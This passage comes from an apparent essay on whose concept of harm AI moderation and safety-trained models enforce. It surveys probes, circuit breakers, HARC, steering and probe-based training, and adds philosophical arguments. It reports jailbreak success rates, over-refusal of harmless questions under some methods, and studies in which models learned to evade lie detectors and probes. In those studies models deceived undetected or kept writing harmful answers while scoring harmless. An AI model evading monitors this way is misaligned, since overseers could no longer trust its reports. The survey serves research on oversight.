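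The fix is to judge separately whether a text targets a protected group and whether it is hostile. Girón and colleagues have a language model answer ten questions, including these two, and a small decision tree turns the answers into a verdict. "You are human garbage" would get a "no" to the first question and a "yes" to the second, a difference that a single hostility score can't represent. Their method was less accurate than ordinary trained classifiers on familiar datasets, but its performance dropped less on new ones.

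The third system separates two statements that people consider equally hateful. Lowering its threshold to 0.25 would flag the statement about women, but also the personal abuse. A developer could lower the threshold only for statements about women, but this would make false alarms more likely for harmless ones. It would also work only if the score separates hateful statements about women from harmless ones. Wang and Song's models gave confidence scores, but the scores for wrong answers were about the same for every group, so the researchers concluded that a confidence threshold would not close the gap. To fix this kind of mismatch, a developer has to change how the model groups the cases or use a different model.

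## What changes when the internal category becomes a training target?

A detector may block or pass the wrong outputs, but the model that wrote them stays the same. The developer can correct these errors by moving the threshold or fitting a new probe, then score the same outputs again. Training the model to get low scores changes the model and reinforces whatever lowers the score. The model may learn to write less harmful text, but it may also learn to avoid things that usually accompany harm, or to represent harm in a way the probe doesn't detect.

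Used as a training target, the earlier probe that confused phrasing with harm could teach the model to write harmful texts with unusual phrasing. Its direction, (0.97, 0.24), gave far more weight to phrasing than to harm, and its threshold was 2.06. A typical harmful text, at (4, 1), scores 4.12. Removing the harm but keeping the phrasing only lowers the score to 3.88, so the text is still flagged. If training instead keeps the harm and reduces the number for phrasing from 4 to 1.8, the score falls to 1.99 and the text passes.

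Using the internal category as a training target is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave (2025) quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

### Circuit breakers

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which locates a concept in a model's activations and then reads or changes those activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) applies this idea to harm and compares two uses of a harmful representation. A monitor can detect it and halt the answer, or training can change the representation itself. Circuit breakers use training, which pushes the activations for harmful text away from where they were in the original model and keeps those for ordinary text in place.

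A model altered in this way often produces garbled text instead of refusing. Yang and colleagues studied representation interventions, including circuit breakers, and found that jailbreaks could make these models produce random, repeated or nonsensical text. The training objective mainly specifies where harmful activations should not be and leaves much of what the model should write instead undefined.

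Estimates of the protection also vary. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an automated attack called PAIR succeeded 7.8% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B with circuit breakers, while *HARC* reports a success rate of 51.5%. The two studies set up the attack differently, so neither figure reliably predicts how well circuit breakers would work elsewhere.

### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

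*HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling and published in July 2026, is aimed at jailbreaks that suppress refusal while the model still registers harm. The researchers measure p_harm, the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of a request and the harmfulness direction. They measure p_refuse in the same way for the refusal direction, at a slightly later token. Training then reduces these penalties:

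for a harmful request: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

for a harmless request: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_refuse)

Here m is a margin that both similarities should reach on harmful requests. Suppose m is 0.5, and a jailbreak produces similarities of 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal. The harmfulness term of the penalty is then 0 and the refusal term is 0.4, so training can reduce the penalty only by raising the refusal similarity.

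Despite the method's name, neither penalty links the two numbers directly. Training raises both on harmful requests and lowers both on harmless ones, and the method relies on this to form a link between them. After training, the two directions were in fact closer together in the trained layers.

Sometimes a model's activations reflect harm only after it has begun to write harmful content, so the researchers apply the same penalties to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless ones. The researchers remeasure the directions every 200 training steps and blend the new ones with the old, because training shifts the activations.

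The table shows the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak and how often the model refused harmless questions from XSTest. Ordinary refusal training used the same examples as HARC. RepBend is another method that trains on internal directions.

| Method | Jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless refused, Llama | Jailbreaks, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
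| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100.0% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC made Qwen and Llama much harder to jailbreak and reduced their refusals of harmless questions. On a second set of harmless requests, CoCoNot, refusals fell from 9.4% to 4.2% for Qwen but rose slightly for Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%. HARC includes a training term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, which ordinary refusal training lacked, so some of HARC's advantage on harmless questions may come from that term and not from the directions.

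HARC did little against CodeAttack, which presents harmful requests as programming tasks. The attack's success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. The training data probably contained few or no prompts of this kind, and the model did not group them with the harmful prompts it had trained on. The researchers instead argue that the penalty provided almost no training signal because the activations for these prompts were nearly at right angles to both directions. That can't be quite right, because a cosine changes fastest at a right angle. Under either explanation, HARC mostly extends refusal to cases that the model already represents as harmful, so any gap in the model's category will probably remain in the trained refusal.

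### A separate direction for each principle

A single harmfulness direction treats all harms alike. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) uses a separate direction for each of 20 safety principles, such as physical harm, privacy and cultural sensitivity. Its method steers a model while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so it changes outputs without training the model to score better.

The researchers studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before their final answer. Two language models judged both parts under every principle on a scale from 1 to 5. For each principle, the researchers took the direction from the average activations of the unsafe examples to those of the safe ones. When a new prompt arrives, the method applies this check to its activations h:

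g = ‖h − μ_safe‖ − ‖h − μ_unsafe‖

If h is 5 units from the safe average and 3 from the unsafe one, g is 5 − 3 = 2. The method adds a principle's direction to the activations only if g exceeds a set margin, so a prompt about tax fraud doesn't have to trigger the direction for sexual content.

On 2,000 held-out prompts, steering reduced unsafe reasoning traces from 237 to 54 (77.2%) for MiMo 7B, but unsafe final answers fell only from 212 to 161. For a 7B DeepSeek model, both counts fell by about 44%, and the model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on general tests. The other two models lost more accuracy. Language-model judges produced all these counts and also supplied the labels for the directions, so the counts measure how well steering removes what the judges label unsafe. The judges agreed with three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, though the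 check covered only 80 samples.

On the smallest model, steering with the check reduced the unsafe rate from 0.60 to 0.15, but applying all 20 directions to every prompt without it reduced the rate by only 0.05. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.05, so this test may have used as few as 20 prompts. Applying every direction may have worked less well because the directions overlap, as those of Shah and colleagues' 55 probes did. If the 20 directions are nearly parallel, applying them all pushes the activations almost 20 times as far as applying one.

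### Do these methods reach the concept of harm?

Yang and colleagues ask whether methods like these change a model's concept of harm or something narrower. They argue that a faithful intervention should remove the concept wherever it occurs, including in unfamiliar jailbreaks, and leave harmless abilities intact.

They offer a theorem to show that this is impossible when harm is not confined to a simple linear part of the activations. According to the theorem, any change that removes all information about harm distorts the activations more than replacing them all with a constant, which would destroy all other information about the prompt. This is too strong as stated. Suppose the activations consist of two independent numbers, one for the topic and one for harm. Replacing the second with its average removes all information about harm and leaves the topic untouched. Removing all information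 about harm damages other information the model needs only if the two are entangled, which is an empirical question.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with ReFT and LoFiT, two methods that learn small changes to a model's activations, on 10,000 illegal instructions paired with refusals and 60,000 helpful examples. Afterwards, plain illegal requests succeeded 6.0% of the time with ReFT and 2.5% with LoFiT. The rates averaged 44.3% and 44.9% across six kinds of jailbreak. The model learned to refuse familiar requests, but much of this did not carry over to disguised ones.

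The researchers then rewrote the training answers so that the model names the unsafe concept in a request, such as "evading law enforcement", before refusing. Average jailbreak success fell to 22.4% for ReFT and 10.4% for LoFiT. When they replaced the specific concepts with one generic phrase, jailbreak success rose again, so naming the particular harm seems to matter.

These results show that good behaviour on familiar requests is weak evidence that training has acted on a model's concept of harm. ReFT and LoFiT learn whatever change produces the desired answers, whether or not it involves that concept, so the results don't show that the concept is impossible to locate.

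### A moderation service's score as the target

The target can also be another model's category. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* minimises the highest harm score that OpenAI's moderation service gives to a model's answer by adjusting the numbers that represent each prompt token at the model's input. It tries small random changes, checks how each affects the score, and moves the numbers in the direction that lowers the score. The changes are so small that the numbers still correspond to the original words. The model's weights stay the same, so the search has to start again for every prompt.

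On 2,000 adversarial prompts, the number of flagged answers fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B. It also fell to 0 for two of the other three models, and from 278 to 59 for the smallest, Gemma 3 1B.

However, the same service supplies both the target and the measure of success. The search stops once the score is below 0.1, so a flag count of zero mainly shows that the search worked. If the service gives a harmful answer a low score, the method leaves it unchanged. The method also alters some harmless refusals, because a refusal that repeats the harmful request can get a high score. Moderation scores did not rise on 210 harmless prompts, but such scores can't show whether the answers remained useful.

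### Training on a probe's score

The most direct test of Goodhart's worry is to train a model against a probe and then check both its behaviour and the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this with a Llama model whose refusals the researchers had removed and a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. At each step, the model writes answers and a probe gives each token a score z, with positive scores meaning harmful. The training penalty is

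the average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z)

A token that scores 2 adds a penalty of 3, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

When the researchers left the probe unchanged, the penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers, scored from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The models' activations had moved to the "harmless" side of the boundary while their answers remained harmful. Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers refitted the probe after every step. The refitted probe followed the representation as it shifted, which left the model fewer ways to lower the penalty without changing its answers.

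The answers were often strange, though. Training used the probe to specify what to avoid, but nothing specified what a good answer was. In the refitted runs that the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful requests. One model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by defining a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were disrupted text, especially from Mistral.

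Training against dishonesty worked better. On a test of honesty under pressure, training with a refitted probe raised Qwen3 14B's score from 0.47 to 0.63. A version with several linear probes raised it to 0.75, with coherent answers.

Constantly refitting the probe during training didn't make these models hard to probe. Some interpretability researchers had expected refitting to be riskier than keeping the probe unchanged, because it might reward a model for becoming hard to probe at all, whereas a developer can replace an unchanged probe after training. New linear probes ranked a harmful text above a harmless one 85% to 90% of the time after training, compared with 88% and 89% for the original models. But these figures come from stored texts in the same collection that trained the probes. They show that the models still distinguished harmful text when they processed it, but not that a probe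 would catch the harmful answers the models still write.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compares training on a probe with training on a text classifier. A small Gemma model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and either the probe or the classifier picked the best and worst. The model was then trained to prefer the best. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and to 11% with the classifier. However, new probes detected toxicity with a ranking accuracy of 92.6% after training on the probe, but only 77.0% after training on the classifier. Training on outputs can therefore damage a monitor too. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

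Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector could produce either honest models or models that evade the detector. They gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If the detector catches a fraction d of lies, a randomly chosen lie earns 2 − 3d on average, which is less than the reward for a truthful answer when d exceeds one third. But a model that learns which kinds of lie the detector misses can earn 2 nearly every time. In some runs, more than 85% of answers were deceptive. Models were more likely to become honest when the detector was more accurate, when they explored fewer new answers, and when the penalty for departing from the original model was stronger.

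The detector in that study read the original model's activations, so the trained model couldn't evade it by changing its own representations, but it could still change its text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) also scores answers with an unchanged copy of the original model, to reduce false statements. The full system made Gemma 3 12B 58% less likely to make false statements, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes on its own. The rest came from detecting and correcting its claims.

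### Acting on the cause of an output

Training on outputs rewards answers that look good, whatever produced them. The argument for internal targets is that if training changes the processing that leads to harmful answers, the improvement may be harder to undo. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports this with results from models trained with refitted probes. A standard technique for removing refusals raised the harmfulness of an ordinary Llama chat model from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the harmfulness of the probe-trained models by at most 0.07.

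The evidence that internal targets generalise better is mixed. HARC allowed fewer jailbreaks than ordinary refusal training, but ordinary training already held the success rate to 9% or less on three of the four attacks against Llama. HARC's clearer advantage on Llama was that it refused fewer harmless questions. Probe training beat training on preferred answers when examples were scarce, but the two performed about equally with 5,000 pairs.

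The main objection is that developers need an independent check, and good scores on outputs and probes no longer provide one if developers train on both. Defenders reply that all training uses imperfect measures, and that making one kind of probe unreliable doesn't necessarily make every other way of reading a model unreliable. The experiments so far support careful research rather than a ban, but they involve small models and short training runs. They don't justify using the same probe as both training target and monitor.

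Training also makes a badly drawn category harder to notice and correct. The Instagram user in Brazil could point to a removed post, and the Oversight Board could compare it with the written rule. A model that has learned to avoid breast examinations along with pornography may produce something else, leaving no blocked output to appeal and no score near a threshold to review. Moving a threshold won't restore the missing answers, so the developer would have to notice the gap and retrain the model.

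## Whose concept of harm is being enforced?

Asking whose concept of harm a system enforces can mean asking what caused a decision or who has the authority to correct it. An engineer can investigate the cause by changing one part of the system and checking whether the decision changes, but this kind of experiment can't show who has the authority to overrule it. Instagram's software removed the Brazilian post about breast cancer, but it didn't determine what the nudity rule meant, so the Oversight Board could call the removal a mistake.

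Most verdicts have several causes. If a platform blocked the cancer institute's photograph, a higher threshold would have let it pass, but so might training on more medical photographs labelled as harmless. As the earlier table showed, different people supply the threshold and the labels, so several of them have some claim to the concept of harm being enforced.

### Four candidates

The argument that the concept is the developer's is that the company writes the policy, picks the model and sets the threshold, and can change any of these after a complaint. If it keeps using a classifier after learning how it errs, it has accepted those errors, much as a newspaper is responsible for an article that its editor approved without reading. But a company can be responsible for a decision it didn't intend. Instagram's software, for example, removed a post that Instagram's own written rule allowed.

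Annotators can point out that an ordinary trained classifier learns a policy only through their labels. If they label medical photographs as pornography, the classifier will learn to do the same, regardless of the policy on medical images. In the essay *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth argues that any process for collecting data on what people want is at best a proxy for what they want. With good enough data, a learner can score best by predicting the results of that process, including its mistakes. More labels may therefore bring a classifier closer to the annotators' concept of harm without bringing it closer to the policy's. But the annotators' authority comes from the developer, which hired them to apply its definitions.

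For cases unlike any labelled example, a model relies on similarities it learned from text and pictures made by millions of people. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain why these similarities tend to resemble human ones. People encounter mountains, trails and camping together, so they write about them together, and training places the words close together. The same process gives "dragon" nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, even though dragons don't exist. The model that judged harm for Bai and colleagues must have drawn most of its concept of harm from other people's writing. Those writers never agreed on a concept of harm, and nobody can ask them about a new case.

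The concept being enforced may also be the model's own, because the model's grouping may match nobody else's. Microsoft's annotators presumably never intended a bra held next to a man to raise his raciness score to 99%. Similarly, an adult who learned the word "rude" from parents and teachers may have a concept of rudeness that differs from all of theirs, and we would still call it the adult's own. "The model's concept" is often the best short explanation of what caused a verdict, but letting that concept determine what counts as harmful is a further step.

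### Deferring to experts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that what a word applies to doesn't depend only on what is in a speaker's head. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, he imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so a person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they called "water", even though the word applied to a different liquid on each planet.

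Moderation provides a similar case without the science fiction. Suppose a medical forum and a children's site use the same image classifier. A photograph of a breast examination produces identical activations on both, but "prohibited nudity" covers it on the children's site and not on the forum. The activations therefore can't determine what the policy's words apply to. (On Twin Earth the difference comes from chemistry, whereas here it comes from what the two sites decided.)

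Putnam also described how people use words they only partly understand. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Someone who buys a gold ring doesn't need to know how to test for gold, as long as an expert does.

Deferring to experts is reasonable for some harms. Few people know which chemicals can be turned into a nerve agent, but chemists do, so it makes sense for Anthropic's rules on chemical weapons to take their list of substances from a treaty. A model could become one of the experts if laboratory tests confirmed its classifications of new substances. But Putnam pointed out that some words, such as "chair", don't depend on experts the way "gold" does, and "obscene" seems closer to "chair". No laboratory test could show that a community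 was wrong about which pictures offend it, so there is no comparable way to check a supposed expert, human or model.

### Finite examples and the rules that fit them

Even an undisputed authority has to convey its decisions through examples or words, and neither may determine what it meant. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations*. Saul Kripke developed it in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls his work the most widely discussed commentary on the subject.

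Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If you had meant "quadd" rather than add, the answer should have been 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both operations, so your past answers don't show which one you meant. Your dispositions don't show it either. They also cover only a finite number of sums, as *Meaning and Rule-Following* points out, so another quus-like operation will fit them as well.

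Labelled examples leave the same gap. One of Wang and colleagues' probes had apparently learned to classify prompts as harmful or harmless roughly according to whether they resembled the harmful prompts in one particular collection. The training labels couldn't exclude this rule, because they fitted it as well as the intended one.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) concludes that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture what "plus" means. But people also learn words from a finite number of uses, so this criticism would apply to them as well as to models. Kripke's sceptic was talking about people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic argues that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life determines what the speaker means.

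If "harmful" means whatever a model's activations place on the harmful side, no verdict can be wrong. The 99% score for the bra would be correct by definition, and if retraining lowered it to 5%, that would be correct too. To call a verdict a mistake, people need a standard other than the system that produced it. This is the main reason the model should not have final authority over what counts as harmful, however large its part in causing the verdict.

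*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises Kripke's reading, in which the standard comes from public practice. People teach one another by example, correct one another and mostly agree on how to continue. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can produce outputs that fit arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct the result. On this view, a filter enforces a rule only as part of an arrangement in which people can challenge its verdicts, as the Brazilian user did. Such an arrangement won't settle every case, because a community has made only finitely many corrections and its members may disagree about the next one.

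### Words with no neutral use

Correction cannot settle every disagreement. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compared two disputes about a picture. People who disagree about whether it is an oil painting normally agree on what "oil painting" means, but those who disagree about whether it is a work of art may also disagree about how to use that phrase. Gallie argued that the second kind of dispute can be genuine, with respectable arguments on each side, even though no argument will ever end it.

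To explain how, he imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which the champions are the team that plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and each has supporters who believe the game should be played its way. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams can acknowledge that team as the "effective champions" without admitting that it plays best.

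Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept are that

- it credits something with a valued achievement;
- the achievement has several parts;
- people can reasonably rank those parts differently;
- the achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict;
- each side knows that others use the word differently and has some grasp of their criteria.

"Harmful" and "obscene" don't meet Gallie's first condition, since they condemn things instead of crediting them with an achievement, so we have to extend his account to cover them. The other conditions fit fairly well. A joke about disability can hurt someone, express contempt and make a political point at once, and people disagree about which of these matters most. Nudity policies also involve art, one of Gallie's own examples. Bluesky's "nudity" label covers artistic nudes, so anyone who applies it may have to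 take a side on what art is.

For words like these, a developer can't look up a neutral definition. It can choose which rule to enforce, but that doesn't make the rule right about harm. Users can accept a platform's definition as the effective champion and keep arguing against it. But not every definition counts as a rival, because Gallie also required the competing teams to have developed their styles from a shared exemplar, whose play they all recognise as the way to play the game. People who argue about a tasteless joke can likewise agree that a death threat is harmful.

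### Concepts before values

A developer may not be able to avoid these arguments by inferring what people care about from their choices. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that such inferences can be badly wrong if the system ignores the concepts behind the choices. For example, the system might infer that someone standing in a bike lane wants to be hit by a bicycle, when that person doesn't know what a bike lane is.

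Their model builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches a person act and infers which rewards the person is pursuing. If R is a possible set of rewards and ζ is the path that the person took, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

The standard method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation. Rane and colleagues also infer the person's "construal", T̃, a simplified picture of which actions are possible and where they lead:

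P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. Suppose an observer watches three trips. On the first, the bakery opens onto the street and Alice goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. The table uses invented numbers, on the assumption that 95% of the time Alice goes to her favourite of the places she thinks she can reach.

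| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

If the four possibilities were equally likely beforehand, an observer who considers them all concludes there is about a 90% probability that Alice prefers the bakery. The standard method uses only the two rows marked "Yes" and gives a probability of 5%. This confident answer is wrong because the method treats her ignorance as a preference.

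Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes. They then showed the paths to 100 people and asked them to infer whether each walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal the walker preferred. In the hard case, where the walker missed the shortcuts and so reached the preferred goal in only one maze of three, 70% of participants identified the preference. In the other three cases, 98% or 99% did. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the model that infers construals and at 0.757 with the standard one.

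These correlations rest on only four cases, so they're weak evidence that people reason as the better model does. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the shortcuts. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for someone else's picture of a situation when prompted, but not how often they do it unprompted.

If a reviewer approves a photograph of a breast examination, a moderation system that represents it only as a nude picture could infer that the reviewer tolerates pornography. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to disagreements between people. A young child who believes that a taller glass always holds more juice will struggle to agree with an adult on fair shares, even if both want to be fair.

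But harm differs from juice and bike lanes. Alice and the child are each missing a fact, whereas two people can know every fact about a picture and still disagree about whether it is harmful, because they care about different things. A system could learn what a bike lane is before it learned anything about whether cyclists matter. It's hard to see how it could learn what harm is without also learning what people value, so "concepts first" can't be a strict order here.

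### Would capable learners find the same categories?

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* proposes that some concepts are natural abstractions, summaries that keep the information relevant to things far away and drop details whose distant effects disappear in noise. He uses this idea to explain why neural networks of many designs end up with a simple internal representation of "tree", although nobody built one in. "Tree" leaves out details such as the exact positions of the tree's molecules. Any learner with limited capacity has a reason to use such summaries. If "harm" were one too, the developer, the annotators, the writers and the model might all have roughly the same concept, and it would matter much less whose the system enforced.

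Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. He later said he had meant the things people value, and that he was undecided about whether values themselves are natural abstractions.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A concept Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

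- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions. We can measure it in either half of the container, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one half by examining those in the other. Suppose the second agent uses a different concept that fully explains the connection between the two halves. Anything we can learn from either half alone must be part of that connection, so the second agent can work out the temperature too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee.

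To see whether the result extends from "tree" to "obscene", let X₁ and X₂ be the verdicts of two random samples of 1,000 people from the same town on whether a picture is obscene. Nearly the same share of each sample will say yes, so the town's opinion comes close to a natural latent. Capable models could all learn it, but they could also learn the opinion of the next town, which may be quite different. Each town's standard could then be a natural abstraction even if no single standard for "obscene" is, and the developer would still have to choose which to enforce.

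The guarantee is also weakest for borderline cases. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The majority result in one batch nearly always matches the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. If we replace "heads" with "obscene", the almost fair coins are pictures that divide the town, and the two groups could easily return opposite majorities on them.

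Evidence from real models is mixed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) rechecked earlier findings that different models converge on the same representations. It found that much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry was an artefact of the models' width and depth, but that agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does not find the same agreement about the distances between those neighbours. This matters for any filter that compares a distance with a threshold. Two models might both place a life drawing near pornography, but only one might place it close enough for the filter to block.

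Convergence would also mean less for "obscene" than for "tree". Ramidi and Scharp attribute the structure models share to the common experience of the people who produced the data, and they note that many theorists doubt that words such as "good" describe the world at all. If every model drew the line around "obscene" in the same place, that might be because they had all learned from the same writers. I think the natural abstraction argument is plausible for many things that harm involves, such as injury, poison and fear, but it is much weaker for a word whose boundary depends on how people react.

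### Can a specification of harm ever be complete?

If models can't be relied on to find a single concept of harm, developers could try to write one down in full. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no system can do this when the standard of harm lies outside it. Let O be the true verdict on a randomly chosen case and S the verdict that the specification gives. The entropy H(O) measures our uncertainty about the true verdict before we consult the specification. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. In this notation, Young's theorem is

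I(O; S) < H(O)

Mutual information can never exceed entropy, so the theorem would certainly be true with "≤" in place of "<". Whether the strict version holds depends on a standard identity:

I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after we consult the specification. If it is zero, the two sides of Young's inequality are equal. The theorem therefore holds only if every specification leaves some harm undetermined, which Young has to show.

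Young argues in a proof sketch that because O is external to the system, it contains information that the specification lacks. This doesn't follow, because a specification can copy information from outside the system. If "harmful" meant "on the treaty's list of chemicals", a specification that copied the list would fully determine what counts as harmful, even though diplomats wrote the list elsewhere.

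Two supporting arguments have similar problems. Young imagines that people's labels for 1,000 medical triage cases have an entropy of 0.8 bits, while a system's predictions capture 0.4 bits. The difference would show that this system falls short, but it wouldn't show that every system must. Young also argues that any ambiguity in "harm" makes H(O) greater than zero and that this guarantees a gap. But entropy above zero doesn't guarantee a gap, because information can remove all of it. For example, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and looking at the coin reduces that to zero.

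Young may still be right about most real policies. New kinds of case keep appearing, and policies leave some cases undecidable, like those in Lu and colleagues' tests, so we should expect some uncertainty to remain. But the amount of uncertainty matters more than whether there is any. For example, if half of all cases are harmful, and a policy settles 95% of cases correctly and leaves the rest as toss-ups, it supplies 0.95 of the 1 bit needed. Young's advice to build systems that recognise uncertain cases and treat them cautiously is sensible whether or not the theorem holds.

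The theorem also assumes that every case has one true verdict, and Gallie denied this for contested words. If two communities disagree about a tenth of all pictures, a specification that matches one community perfectly would be wrong about a tenth of pictures by the other's standard. Adding detail to the specification wouldn't help, so someone has to choose between the communities or give the decision to a body that both accept, such as a jury.

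## Do models follow differences in what cultures count as harmful?

Disagreement between real communities is hard to measure because people within a community also disagree, and they sometimes change their own answers, as the students in the earlier study did about bookends. Researchers have to show that people differ more between communities than within them before they can ask whether a model follows the difference.

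### How far people differ

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected harm ratings of 1,000 AI-generated pictures from 637 people. They recruited similar numbers from 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age range and ethnicity. Participants saw pictures with their prompts and rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. Each picture received about 32 ratings.

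The raters agreed only slightly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on ordinary pictures would probably be higher, because the researchers favoured pictures that had divided trained raters in an earlier project.

Group membership explains little of this disagreement. A woman's rating was higher than a man's 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the largest gap between ethnic groups, the figure was 57%. For the youngest and oldest raters it was 50.3%, which is statistically significant but too small to matter. When raters predicted how others would react, the figures for gender and ethnicity fell to 52% and 53%, which suggests that people recognise some harms they don't feel themselves.

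Some narrower groups were more distinctive. The researchers divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.04 for raters aged 18 to 27 and about 1.4 for Black raters of that age.

They also looked for pictures that one group would flag and everyone else would pass. They repeatedly drew five ratings from each side and kept the pictures for which this happened in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, they kept 24 to 28 for each of the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups. But each picture had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, so the draws mostly reused the same few people. Some of these pictures may have offended those individuals and not the group as a whole.

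The raters also left 5,372 comments, which Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, used to study their reasons. Some disagreements had little to do with values. One rater dismissed a distorted face as a flaw in the picture, while another took a different distorted face as a sign of pain. Other comments expressed fear, disgust or concern for people who had lived through something similar, none of which had a category on the form. (A third of the raters left no comments, so the reasons come disproportionately from people who like to explain themselves.)

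Wang and colleagues tested whether women gave higher ratings because many of the pictures sexualised women. After they removed 350 pictures that were sexual or concerned gender, the gap between a rater's scores for harm to self and harm to others still differed between men and women by almost the same amount. Something other than seeing their own group depicted must therefore explain most of that difference.

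### Separating culture from noise

All of these raters lived in Britain or the United States. To compare countries, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that gave both the raters' demographics and their countries, and found eight (*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, 2026).

They then modelled the rating H that rater i gives to item j:

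H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here β₀ is the overall average, u_i is how strict the rater is in general, v_j is how harmful people generally find the item, and ε_ij is the remainder. A person who objects to everything has a high u_i, which keeps their strictness from distorting the estimates for the items. The researchers added terms for age, gender and ethnicity, then a term for the rater's cultural zone, and checked whether each addition improved the fit. The zones come from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which groups countries by their answers to the World Values Survey and by their history.

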